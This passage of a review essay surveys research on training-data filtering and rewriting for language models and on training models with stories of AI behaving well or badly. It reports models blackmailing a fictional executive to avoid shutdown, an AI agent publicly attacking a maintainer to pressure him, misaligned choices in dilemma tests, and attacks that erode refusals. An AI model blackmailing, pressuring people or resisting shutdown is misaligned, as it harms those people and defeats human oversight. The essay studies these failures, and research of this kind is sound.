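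McGuire's experiments don't test his claim that sheltered beliefs are especially fragile. To show this, he would also have had to attack beliefs that people often hear disputed and find that they weakened less. The experiment in the table exposed students to refuted objections for only five minutes at a time, and the attack came in the same two-hour session. It therefore tested a brief break from sheltering rather than the effects of growing up with or without it.

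No group read the weak objections without the refutation. The experiments therefore support presenting a bad argument along with an answer to it, which resembles active mediation, but they don't support exposing people to bad arguments without an answer.

Resisting an attack on a belief also isn't the same as reasoning well, because a refutation can protect a false belief just as well as a true one. Doctors no longer recommend a yearly chest X-ray for everyone, so students who stopped believing in it ended up closer to current medical advice than those who didn't.

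### Later work on inoculation

In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains published a meta-analysis of 54 tests of inoculation. Inoculated people resisted persuasion better than people who had received no defence (d = 0.43 on average) and better than people who had received only supporting arguments. The advantage of refutation over supporting arguments therefore extends well beyond McGuire's own experiments.

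Some of McGuire's detailed findings have not held up. Banas and Rains found that refutation protected people about equally well against objections they had seen refuted and against new ones. Their result is probably more reliable than McGuire's because it draws on many more participants. McGuire's students may also have had too little time to think of their own reasons before the attack on their beliefs.

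The protection may also extend to other topics. *Examining the “Blanket of Protection” Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) tested people's attitudes on three topics that the inoculation message had not covered. On two of them, inoculated people argued back more against an attack and changed their minds less than a control group did. This suggests that people learn a habit of arguing back as well as particular answers. The habit isn't reliable, though, since the protection didn't extend to the third topic.

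Researchers are less sure why inoculation works. According to Fransen (2023), the theory says that inoculation requires both a refutation and a sense of threat, meaning that people realise their belief is open to attack and become motivated to defend it. But Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threatened. They also found that protection lasted over short delays but weakened after about two weeks. If so, one lesson can't prepare a child for arguments he will hear years later.

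### From toothbrushing to honesty

Some moral beliefs look a lot like McGuire's truisms. Almost all of the Romanian children Butean interviewed rated lying as bad, and few of them can have heard a serious argument for lying. Inoculation might well help these children resist a friend who argues that lying to teachers isn't wrong.

But people often do wrong without changing their minds about what is wrong. The children who lied about peeking at a toy were giving in to temptation, which can't be refuted the way an argument can.

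A depiction of wrongdoing usually contains no argument to refute. A film can show a burglary, for example, without anyone in it claiming that burglary is right. The closest match to McGuire's refutational defence is a story in which the burglar excuses himself, perhaps by pointing out that the shop is insured, and another character explains why that doesn't make it acceptable. A child could plausibly learn from such a story to recognise this kind of moral disengagement. McGuire's experiments don't show whether this would work, because they tested beliefs about health, such as those about penicillin. Facts can settle disputes about those beliefs, but people who agree on every fact about a theft can still disagree about whether it was wrong.

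Researchers have since used inoculation to protect attitudes that bear on conduct, including attitudes to smoking, binge drinking and condom use. *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) describes this record as well established, but reports that inoculation messages failed to protect something closer to a moral commitment, participants' New Year resolutions. The messages made people feel that their resolutions were under threat, but did not protect their attitudes to the resolutions, their confidence in keeping them or their intention to do so.

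## Removing, keeping or rewriting harmful text in a language model's training data

Developers can shelter a language model far more thoroughly than parents can shelter a child, because developers choose every document in the model's training data. Many filter that data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual and other harmful content before pretraining and adding separate safety training afterwards.

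Researchers have tested whether filtering helps by training similar models on text with more or less harmful material. Most measured behaviour, either how offensive a model's writing was or how often attacks on it succeeded. A few tested whether a model could recognise offensive text, which is close to moral judgement, but none measured the quality of moral reasoning.

These experiments include text such as racist forum posts, which are themselves insults rather than stories about insults, and so don't depict wrongdoing in the usual sense.

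### Filtering out offensive text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They used the Perspective API, a program that scores how likely a document is to be toxic, meaning profane, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group. They removed documents that scored above a threshold, which cut 2 per cent of the text at the most lenient setting and 39 per cent at the strictest.

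Models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic writing but were the worst at identifying toxic writing, even though the researchers had fine-tuned every model on examples of the identification task. The models that identified toxicity best were trained on text put through a reverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

Filtering also lowered scores on questions unrelated to toxicity, by an average of 2.7 per cent under the strictest filter. Losing so much text may explain some of this drop, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, but it can't explain all of it, because removing the least toxic 8 per cent raised the scores by 1.7 per cent, while removing the most toxic 5 per cent lowered them by 0.7 per cent. Toxic documents may be useful for reasons other than their toxicity. Books contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources, but they also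 scored highly for quality. When the researchers removed books altogether, the models' writing became less toxic, but the models also became worse at recognising toxic text.

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output before any post-training, but people mostly use models that have gone through it. Developers may therefore not have to choose, as these results seemed to suggest, between a model that produces toxic text and one that can't recognise it.

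### Adding text from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, proposed that toxic training text could make toxicity easier to remove later. Their argument depends on how a model represents concepts in its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers often find that a concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, so activations lie further along that direction when the concept is present. A model usually has more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

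Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's direction:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, taken over every other feature j

Here v(i) is a vector of length 1 in the direction of feature i, so the dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is 0 if a feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. If toxicity and informal speech have a cosine of 0.8, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from informal speech, so a developer who suppresses toxicity this way will also make the model more formal.

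Some entanglement is unavoidable when a model has more features than dimensions. With N features in M dimensions, the Welch bound shows that the most entangled feature has an entanglement of at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)). Li, Chen and colleagues first trained a tiny model with 12 features in 4 dimensions, for which this minimum is √(8 / 44), or about 0.43. They trained it to continue simple repeating sequences, some rarer than others. Typical entanglement was about 0.8, far above the minimum, and the rare features were more entangled than the common ones. As the rare sequences became more frequent, their features' entanglement fell towards the average. If real models behave the same way, filtering makes toxicity a rare feature that is hard to suppress without damaging something else.

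The researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They used the same amount of filtered web text for every version and added posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for racist and obscene messages, in proportions from 0 to 25 per cent of the training text. They trained each version twice.

To measure internal detection of toxic text, the researchers fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to the activations of each of the model's 384 attention heads (components that combine information from different parts of a text). When 4chan made up 25 per cent of the training data, the probes were on average about one percentage point better at telling toxic text from harmless text. The average gain was small, but more heads had high accuracy. Those heads matter most for steering, a technique that shifts a model's activations away from an unwanted direction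 while it writes, because the researchers steered only the 30 best heads.

The table shows the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of what the models wrote in response to prompts about minority groups. Prediction loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so an increase indicates damage to its general ability.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
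| Filtered only | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Filtered only | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Filtered only | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the filtered model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the filtered model with strong steering, and it lost much less general ability. This is the paper's best evidence that toxicity had become easier to remove. The score of 2.6 under strong steering is less impressive because loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, making the model's next-token predictions about 1.8 times as uncertain.

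The steered models became less toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose to 10 per cent. Above that share they became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the filtered model. With post-training on pairs of better and worse answers, toxicity fell from 38.9 with no 4chan text to 26.9 with 15 per cent, then rose to 29.3 with 20 per cent. With fine-tuning on example conversations, toxicity fell only from 39.3 to about 37.5 at best in a similar comparison, so the benefit of including 4chan text depends on the post-training method.

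The models trained with 4chan posts may have benefited from the extra text or conversation rather than the toxicity, because the researchers added the posts to a constant amount of filtered text. Comparing them with models given the same amount of polite forum chat instead would show whether the toxicity itself helped. The evidence that the posts helped against deliberate attacks is weaker. Under strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 46 per cent of 200 harmful requests to the filtered model and 38.5 per cent of those to the 4chan model, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

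### Rewriting harmful text

Recontextualisation means rewriting harmful text to keep the facts and explain the harm. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale and compared it with filtering.

The researchers first scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), then had a language model, Llama 3.1, rewrite those that scored from 1 to 3. One original web page showed a postcard of the lynching of three Black men in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920, with little text beyond a caption and an invitation to comment. The rewritten version depicts the same crime but also explains what was wrong with it, through a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent answers that lynchings were a painful part of American history and that racism was often behind them.

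The researchers turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and the other person politely refuses and explains why. They then had Llama turn these refusals into articles with an explicit moral lesson, which they called moral education. Finally, they inserted special markers, called harm tags, at random points in unsafe text. A model that has learned to predict these tags can also help avoid unsafe writing through guided decoding, which compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to a harm tag.

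All the models had 1.7 billion parameters and went through the same kind of safety post-training, after which they all had low attack success rates. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Such training data is harmless, but it often makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rates after this fine-tuning.

| Training text | Attack success rate |
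|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest text only (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harm tags and guided decoding | About 8% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worse than the one trained on unfiltered text. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't learn how to respond to unsafe patterns if it has never seen them, and they compare their method to how adults introduce children to difficult subjects. But keeping only documents that score 0 is much stricter than removing the worst ones, since it also discards material the researchers considered safe enough to rewrite. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed only documents that scored 4 or 5.

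The steps are cumulative, so they don't isolate the effect of each kind of text. Moral education might have done more, or nothing, without the refusals added before it. Maini and colleagues also describe moral education as bringing the largest gain, but in their own figures other steps lowered the rate more. Adding moral education lowered it by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for refusals, 10.2 for adding rewritten text to the safest text, and about 12 for harm tags and guided decoding together.

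The fall after adding refusals is also the least surprising result, because the test counts refusals and the added text consists of them. The rewritten text has a similar problem. Llama had already had safety training, so the new models may have learned its cautious style rather than anything from the explanations. The researchers could have tested the explanations by comparing them with neutral rewrites that kept the same facts but left out the moral comment. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a model to rewrite 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages, which then scored as less toxic than ordinary conversations written by the same model. Even very abusive text can therefore be made polite, but making text polite is different from adding a moral explanation.

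Maini and colleagues suggest that moral education moves a model from following rules to reasoning, and that the model begins to internalise principles. An attack success rate can't show this, because it doesn't measure a model's reasons.

Using harm tags early seemed to matter. When the researchers added the tags only in fine-tuning, the attack success rate after the mathematics training was about 30 per cent, almost four times as high as when the tags had been in the pretraining text.

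### When to introduce the rewritten text

Several of the same researchers then asked whether a model should train on rewritten harmful text from the start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. The models trained on safe text only for the first 0, 20, 60 or 100 per cent of pretraining, then switched to a mixture that included the rewritten text and refusals. The 100 per cent model therefore never trained on the rewritten text or refusals.

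With ordinary decoding and before any post-training, the safe-only model was the least safe of the four, and the models that switched at 20 or 60 per cent were the safest. After post-training and fine-tuning on mathematics, switching at 20 per cent worked best. With harm tags and guided decoding, however, models were generally safest when the new material was included from the beginning, probably because they had longer to learn what the tags meant. Introducing the material early also made it easier for a probe to separate safe from harmful text in the model's activations.

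Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language and facts before learning about harm. Their experiment can't establish this, because a model that switches earlier also sees more safety material. They point out that more material did not consistently produce safer models, so the amount alone can't explain the results. But there may be a best amount of material as well as a best time to introduce it. Separating the two would require giving models the same number of rewritten documents at different stages.

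*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) provides some evidence that a small amount of safety text can help when added late in pretraining. It compares models trained on either ordinary web text or a safety corpus in the final stretch of pretraining, and measures how much their refusals eroded in later training. On one set of harmful requests, the erosion score was 51.2 with web text and 35.7 with the safety corpus. A single pass through the 219-million-token corpus worked about as well as repeating it to reach 500 million tokens.

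The second experiment by Maini's group also found that safe-only training works badly, but it isn't an independent replication because the two studies share most of their authors, training text and tests. None of the four models in the timing study was trained on unfiltered text, so the study shows that safe-only text was worse than safe text with added explanations and refusals, but it can't show whether safe-only text was worse than text with the harmful material left in.

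### Lacking knowledge and lacking a disposition

Filtering has worked well in one area, biology that could help someone make a weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning it. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used a second program to check flagged documents in the later stage of training and put some of them back.

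The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but less dangerous biology, leaving out questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The unfiltered model got 43 per cent right and the filtered ones about 34 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed scores on unrelated tests of general knowledge and common sense.

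The effect of the filtering was also hard to undo. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 training steps, and the models still had difficulty learning it. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that these results seemed to conflict with those on toxic text, and proposed an explanation. Dangerous technical knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, and a model that has never seen those facts can't supply them, even if it doesn't refuse. A tendency to insult people or agree to harmful requests doesn't depend on such facts. A model can write an insult using words it learned from polite documents. To refuse a harmful request, it has to recognise the request as harmful, and filtering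 may have removed the examples that would teach it to do so.

This is close to Bandura's distinction between acquisition and performance. Filtering can keep a model from learning harmful instructions, while rewriting and refusals are meant to make it less likely to use what it has learned. An article that explains a weapon in full and then condemns it would still teach a model how to build it, much as the children in Bandura's experiment learned how to copy an attacker they had seen punished.

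Removing dangerous information from a model's training data doesn't make the model unwilling to provide it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered dangerous questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model with access to a search engine could find such a passage and do the same.

They also retested the models that Maini and colleagues had released. The version trained on filtered text was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered version, and it was much easier to corrupt with a prompt that showed several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. This fits their explanation, but they proposed it after seeing the conflicting results. The two kinds of filtering also came from different teams using models of different sizes, so a cleaner test would apply both filters to the same model.

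In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They blocked learning from individual medical words and phrases, and compared this with removing whole documents. Their largest model filtered by word and phrase predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models.

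Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, which suggests that a model doesn't need to know a subject to refuse questions about it. This may be because a model can easily recognize medical questions by their vocabulary, even if it can't answer them. Harmful requests may be harder to recognize this way because they often use the same words as harmless ones.

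### When harmful answers follow from harmless facts

The line between the two kinds of filtering isn't perfectly clear, because a model may work out a dangerous fact from safe ones. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an invented world of drugs and their effects. They treated a statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as acceptable, since patients need to know about side effects. They counted an answer about how to cause heart failure as harmful, although it contains the same fact in reverse.

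The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this world, then taught them all to refuse harmful questions. They attacked the models by writing the beginning of a compliant answer for them to continue, and by fine-tuning them on harmless data.

| Training text | Harmful answers after a compliant opening | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
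|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5%* |
| Harmful answers rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% | Not compared here |
| All harmful effects removed | Close to 0% | Close to 0% | 53.9% |
| Regular safety judgements added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

*The starting figure from which accuracy fell when the researchers removed all harmful effects.

Rewriting did badly here, probably because the warning left the harmful fact in place. Removing every mention of a harmful effect worked, but it also took away information the models needed to answer safe questions. O'Brien and colleagues avoided a similar loss, perhaps because weapons-related biology is a small part of ordinary web text, whereas harmful effects were a large part of the invented world.

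Li, Tang and colleagues' own method did best. It inserts a short verdict after every passage of about 100 words, marking the passage as safe or as unsafe in a particular way. Maini and colleagues' harm tags appear at random points, so a tag may come before the words it is supposed to mark. A verdict that always follows the passage gives a model practice in judging what it has just read or written. With this method, models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on real web text recognised 91 per cent of unsafe answers, compared with 80 per cent when the verdicts were added only in post-training. The method also led the models to flag slightly more safe answers by mistake.

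Li, Tang and colleagues also attacked the model that Maini and colleagues had released with all their safety measures. It refused nearly all direct requests, but after fine-tuning on harmful examples it complied with more than 75 per cent of harmful requests, and with more than 60 per cent even with guided decoding. These attacks were harsher than the mathematics training in the original study, so the results don't contradict the original figures, but they show that rewriting and tagging offer limited protection against someone determined to remove it. The regular verdicts had the same weakness, as the attack success rate rose from 7 to almost 80 per cent when an attacker controlled both the fine-tuning and how the model was run.

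### What is known about larger models

A much smaller experiment suggests that removing toxic text works better than rewriting it. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used a small collection of text in which about 3 per cent of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the model's social bias, while having a larger model rewrite them reduced it only a little. Removing the same number of harmless sentences had less effect, so the toxicity was responsible. Longpre and colleagues and Li, Chen and colleagues had also found that less toxic text produced less toxic models at the pretraining stage. The experiment measured bias only during that stage, so it doesn't show which model would have been easier to correct afterwards.

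The main experiments on toxic and generally harmful text all used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Li, Tang and colleagues found that their regular verdicts worked in models with up to 4 billion parameters, but they did not test whether safe-only text backfires at that size. The evidence that filtering can remove technical knowledge covers models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford's results suggest that this effect should grow stronger with size. The leading commercial models are far larger than any tested in these studies.

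The benefit of adding toxic text may shrink in larger models. They have more dimensions, which leaves more room for separate features, though they also learn more features. Their training sets are so large that an imperfect filter could leave in a lot of toxic text. The best 4chan model in Li, Chen and colleagues' experiment was trained on about 2 billion tokens of toxic posts. If a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens and the filter missed toxic text amounting to 0.1 per cent of them, the training data would include 10 billion toxic tokens. That might be enough for the model to learn what toxicity is, unless the proportion of toxic text matters more than the amount. We can't tell which matters more from this experiment, because both rose together.

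Developers could help settle this, since they already train large models on filtered text. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that companies that mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed or how they had checked that the filtering worked. Tice and colleagues, who studied text about AI, suggest filtering out the most harmful material, rewriting some of the rest and adding good examples.

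## Training language models on stories of AI behaving badly or well

Language models train on many depictions of AI, from HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to news reports and research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. Developers tell the finished model that it is an AI, so these depictions describe the kind of character it will have to play. They may therefore affect the model differently from racist posts or weapons instructions.

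If a model's training text mostly shows AI systems lying or resisting shutdown, the model may learn to expect this of AIs and do the same. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term they take from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner.

Most experiments on this idea measured which action a model chose in an invented situation. One experiment, on animal welfare, instead graded how well a model's answers took moral considerations into account.

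### How a story could become behaviour

Suppose a prompt describes a newly pretrained model as an AI assistant that an engineer will switch off tonight. In many of the stories the model was trained on, a machine in this position fights back, so the model may assign a high probability to a continuation in which the assistant plans to stop the engineer, even if the model has no wish to survive.

Models can also learn a general claim from documents, such as that AI systems deceive their makers, and apply it in a setting those documents never described. Researchers call this out-of-context learning. On this view, pretraining teaches the model about a persona, and the words "you are an AI assistant" prompt the model to adopt it. Post-training reshapes the persona, but in situations it didn't cover, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining.

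If the hypothesis is right, changing only the text about AI in a model's training data should change how the model behaves when told it is an AI.

### Four models and their reading

Tice and colleagues tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters each. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with material about AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary web text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

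Language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. Two appear in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a later study that used the same collection. One is a pitch for a film in which an AI that checks another AI's code chooses honesty over deception. The other is a news feature about an AI that stays silent about a security flaw. The documents about good behavior often show the AI considering the wrong option before rejecting it, so wrongdoing still appears in them, as it does in the story of Washington and the cherry tree.

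Tice and colleagues based the documents on 2,671 of their test questions, with thousands of documents for each question. They held back the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks on AI safety, to see whether any effect extended beyond the situations in the documents. They also trained versions in which the invented documents appeared only in midtraining. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. In the last column, the models had gone through post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

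| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions | Questions with matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad-AI documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad-AI documents added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Good-AI documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
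| Good-AI documents added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |

The good documents had a very large effect, and it was just as strong on the held-back questions, where the model can't simply have memorised the right answers. But both sets of questions pose the same kind of dilemma in the same two-option format, so the held-back questions test generalisation only slightly beyond the training documents.

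Adding documents about misbehaving AI throughout training raised the rate at which the model chose misbehaviour from 45 to 51 per cent on one set of questions and left it unchanged on the other. Random picking would give 50 per cent, so the increase might only mean that the documents made the model's answers more random. The versions given these documents only in midtraining provide much better evidence. Their rates of 67 and 60 per cent are too high for guessing, so depictions of misbehaving AI can make a model more likely to choose misbehaviour.

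The documents about misbehaving AI systems had less effect when the model was trained on more of them. A model that saw them in both pretraining and midtraining, with ten times as many in pretraining, chose the misaligned action less often than a model that saw them only in midtraining. The first model's misalignment rate fell sharply early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on these documents. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation. They trained each version only once, so they can't rule out an accident of one training run.

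### What the filter removed

Removing text about AI lowered the misalignment rate from 45 to 31 per cent, which suggests that ordinary web text about AI does some harm. But the filter was too broad to show which text was responsible. It removed any document containing a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", as well as any that mentioned a robot or similar entity together with a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". It removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents. From the midtraining data it removed, for example, an article about a public meeting on how the US military could use AI ethically.

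The filter therefore removed technical articles, sober warnings and praise as well as depictions of AI behaving badly. A better test would remove only those depictions and compare the result with that of removing the same amount of neutral text about AI.

The filtered model had read almost nothing about AI but still did better than guessing, perhaps because it applied what it had learned about how people should behave. On a personality test, however, it chose answers indicating narcissism, psychopathy or a manipulative character more often than the unfiltered model did. One such answer was to hack into a business in revenge. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model's answers on that test were closer to random because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

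The filter added little once the model was trained on good documents. On the questions with matching documents, the rate was 4 per cent with both the filter and good documents and 9 per cent with good documents alone, and most of this gap disappeared after post-training.

### After post-training

All the models went through the same post-training, which narrowed the differences between them but didn't remove them. Afterwards, the model with good documents throughout chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model.

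Surprisingly, the model trained with bad documents throughout ended at 21 per cent, better than both the unfiltered and the filtered models. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training, as Li, Chen and colleagues proposed after adding 4chan posts to a model's training data.

That may be right, but it doesn't fully fit the evidence. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic text, whereas the documents showed AI systems deceiving people and seeking power, so it isn't clear how post-training could target behaviour that its examples barely covered. The models that saw bad documents late also ended up worse than the unfiltered model, at 42 per cent or slightly more. If bad examples help at all, they seem to help only when they come early, and the evidence for that comes from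 a single model.

The scores after post-training are less impressive when compared with those of other developers' models. OLMo-2 7B, an open model of about the same size, chose the misaligned action 8 per cent of the time with the same instruction. Better conventional training may therefore improve scores on this test as much as adding good documents does.

The good documents also did not protect the models against later bad training. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became misaligned on unrelated subjects. After one of these fine-tuning runs, the model that had trained on good documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Harmless fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and computer code left the models' misalignment rates roughly unchanged.

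### From multiple choice to conversation

A model that picks the honest one of two options may still lie in a conversation. OpenAI investigated this in March 2026 with a much more capable model, similar to its o4-mini. It made three versions of a pretrained model: one trained on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good documents, one on the same amount of their bad documents, and one on neither. OpenAI then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but left out safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents.

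The three versions came out in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, though the differences were smaller. The versions trained on good and bad documents scored similarly on most of the seven tests based on conversation, but the good-document version did better on a blackmail test and the bad-document version did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. Both matched or beat the version trained on neither. The three versions' average scores did not differ significantly on tests that required carrying out tasks, such as coding problems that the model could pass only by cheating.

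OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may have made the subject more prominent for the model, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. This would explain why both versions sometimes beat the third, but nobody has tested it. One test would be to train a fourth version on neutral documents about AI.

The study doesn't refute the hypothesis, because it covers only one model and one collection of documents. OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may be too few, but that explanation is not very strong, since Tice and colleagues got large effects from about 500 million tokens, though in a much smaller model. The simplest reading is that models learned from these documents how an AI should answer questions like those in the documents, and that this had little effect on their behavior elsewhere.

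### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, began studying the question because of a failure in its own models. In 2025 it gave models from several companies control of email accounts in fictional firms. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive called Kyle planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of trials.

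Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* stressed that the people were fictional and that nobody had seen such behaviour in real use. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic could cite a real case. After the person in charge of a public software project rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how they tried to train this behaviour out of Claude. They used three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or the pretrained models behind them. Both models finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included it.

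### Right actions and good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first invented thousands of situations like those in the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which Claude resisted the temptation. This lowered the misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 per cent.

To get better answers, the researchers next had Claude respond to the same kind of situation with extra instructions to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. Claude did the right thing in both sets of answers, but it explained why at greater length in the new ones. In one, Claude considers falsifying performance data and works through its obligations before deciding to raise its objections openly.

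| What the model trained on | Amount of text | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra examples | None | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice in the last row came from ordinary conversations in which the user, not Claude, could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and Claude helped the user think it through. Yet 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test.

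The advice also helped on a broader automated assessment of Claude's behaviour. Anthropic says that training on situations like those in the tests did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training a model on close copies of a test can therefore hide misbehaviour that persists in other situations.

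Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their evidence supports this but doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The extra instructions changed the attitudes in Claude's answers as well as the amount of explanation, since a model that has just read that it is "deeply opposed to deception" will probably sound more principled throughout. The researchers could have separated the two effects by deleting the explanations from the better answers and training another model on the rest.

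Another of their experiments shows how much the quality of the answers mattered. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers trained the model on the first drafts instead, its misalignment rate was 19 per cent, barely below the untrained model's 22 per cent. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons either, because the rewriting could change both the recommendation and the argument for it.

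The tests measured what the model did, not how well it reasoned, but Kutasov and colleagues include two examples of its thinking. Before the training, a model calls blackmail "an ethical gray area" and goes ahead because its main task is to serve American interests. This resembles the moral disengagement that Bandura described in people. After the training, a model considers five options, rejects blackmail as manipulative and concludes that the company has a right to shut it down. The second passage is better moral reasoning than the first, but two passages chosen by the developer can't show how typical the change was or whether the reasoning produced the decision.

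### Stories about admirable AI

The same researchers also trained pretrained models on stories about an AI that follows the principles in Claude's constitution. A language model wrote the stories, which didn't mention blackmail or the other test situations. A model trained on 14 million tokens of these stories and some ordinary conversations misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the conversations. The second model was trained on no extra stories, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fictional AI's good character was essential.

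The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent with a larger collection that combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution. This is a large improvement, given that the test was not mentioned in the training material, but a model that blackmails someone in about one trial in five is not safe. The 65 per cent is not comparable with the earlier 22 per cent, which was an average over three tests.

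Kutasov and colleagues wrote roughly 12,000 stories in which an AI shows what they call good mental health, for instance by setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. A narrator describes what the character thinks and feels as it decides what to do. Adding these stories to the other documents cut the rates of blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. The researchers acknowledge that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked equally well.

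Tice and colleagues had much less success with fiction. They rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. Training on these novels reduced misaligned choices far less than training on their documents about specific dilemmas. They suggest this may be because most of a novel is plot and scenery, or because a model of 6.9 billion parameters is too small to apply a lesson from a river journey to a decision about deceiving its developers. The AI characters were also often minor, and a model can learn more from a narrator who explains an AI's decisions. The two teams also used different models and tests, so we can't tell from their results which of these differences mattered.

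Models trained on the constitution documents misbehaved less than models that weren't, and this difference persisted through reinforcement learning, in which Anthropic rewarded good responses.

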